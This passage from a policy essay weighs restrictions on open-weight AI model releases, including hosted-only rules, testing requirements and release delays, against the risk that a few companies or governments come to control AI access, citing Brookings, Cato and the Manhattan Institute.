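Restricting open-weight releases could make a different disaster more likely, in which one company or government controls AI that everyone else depends on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed developers at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* focuses more on the state, which could interfere with people's access to information if only a few services supplied it.

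There are strong objections to a permanent hosted-only rule. The power to shut down a runaway network of firms could also be used to cut off a newspaper, a political party or a foreign country. If there were only three suppliers, a government could do either with three orders. The suppliers might also raise prices or copy their customers' ideas, and those customers would have no alternative.

The other rules concentrate power less. A testing requirement leaves people free to own any model that passes, although expensive tests would favour large developers. A short delay leaves customers with an older alternative to the leading suppliers. The Manhattan Institute's trade would give developers legal permission to cooperate in return for scheduled releases. Developers could then agree more easily to slow down, but also to treat their customers badly. The scheduled releases would limit that mistreatment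 by giving customers a way to leave.

The length of a delay could help separate the two kinds of risk. If each strong model stayed on its developer's servers for a year and then became public, a firm with a private copy would be about a year behind. It could refuse an abusive supplier but would struggle to lead a race. But a recipe for a virus doesn't become harmless after a year, so models that could help write one would need a separate rule keeping them closed until defences were ready.
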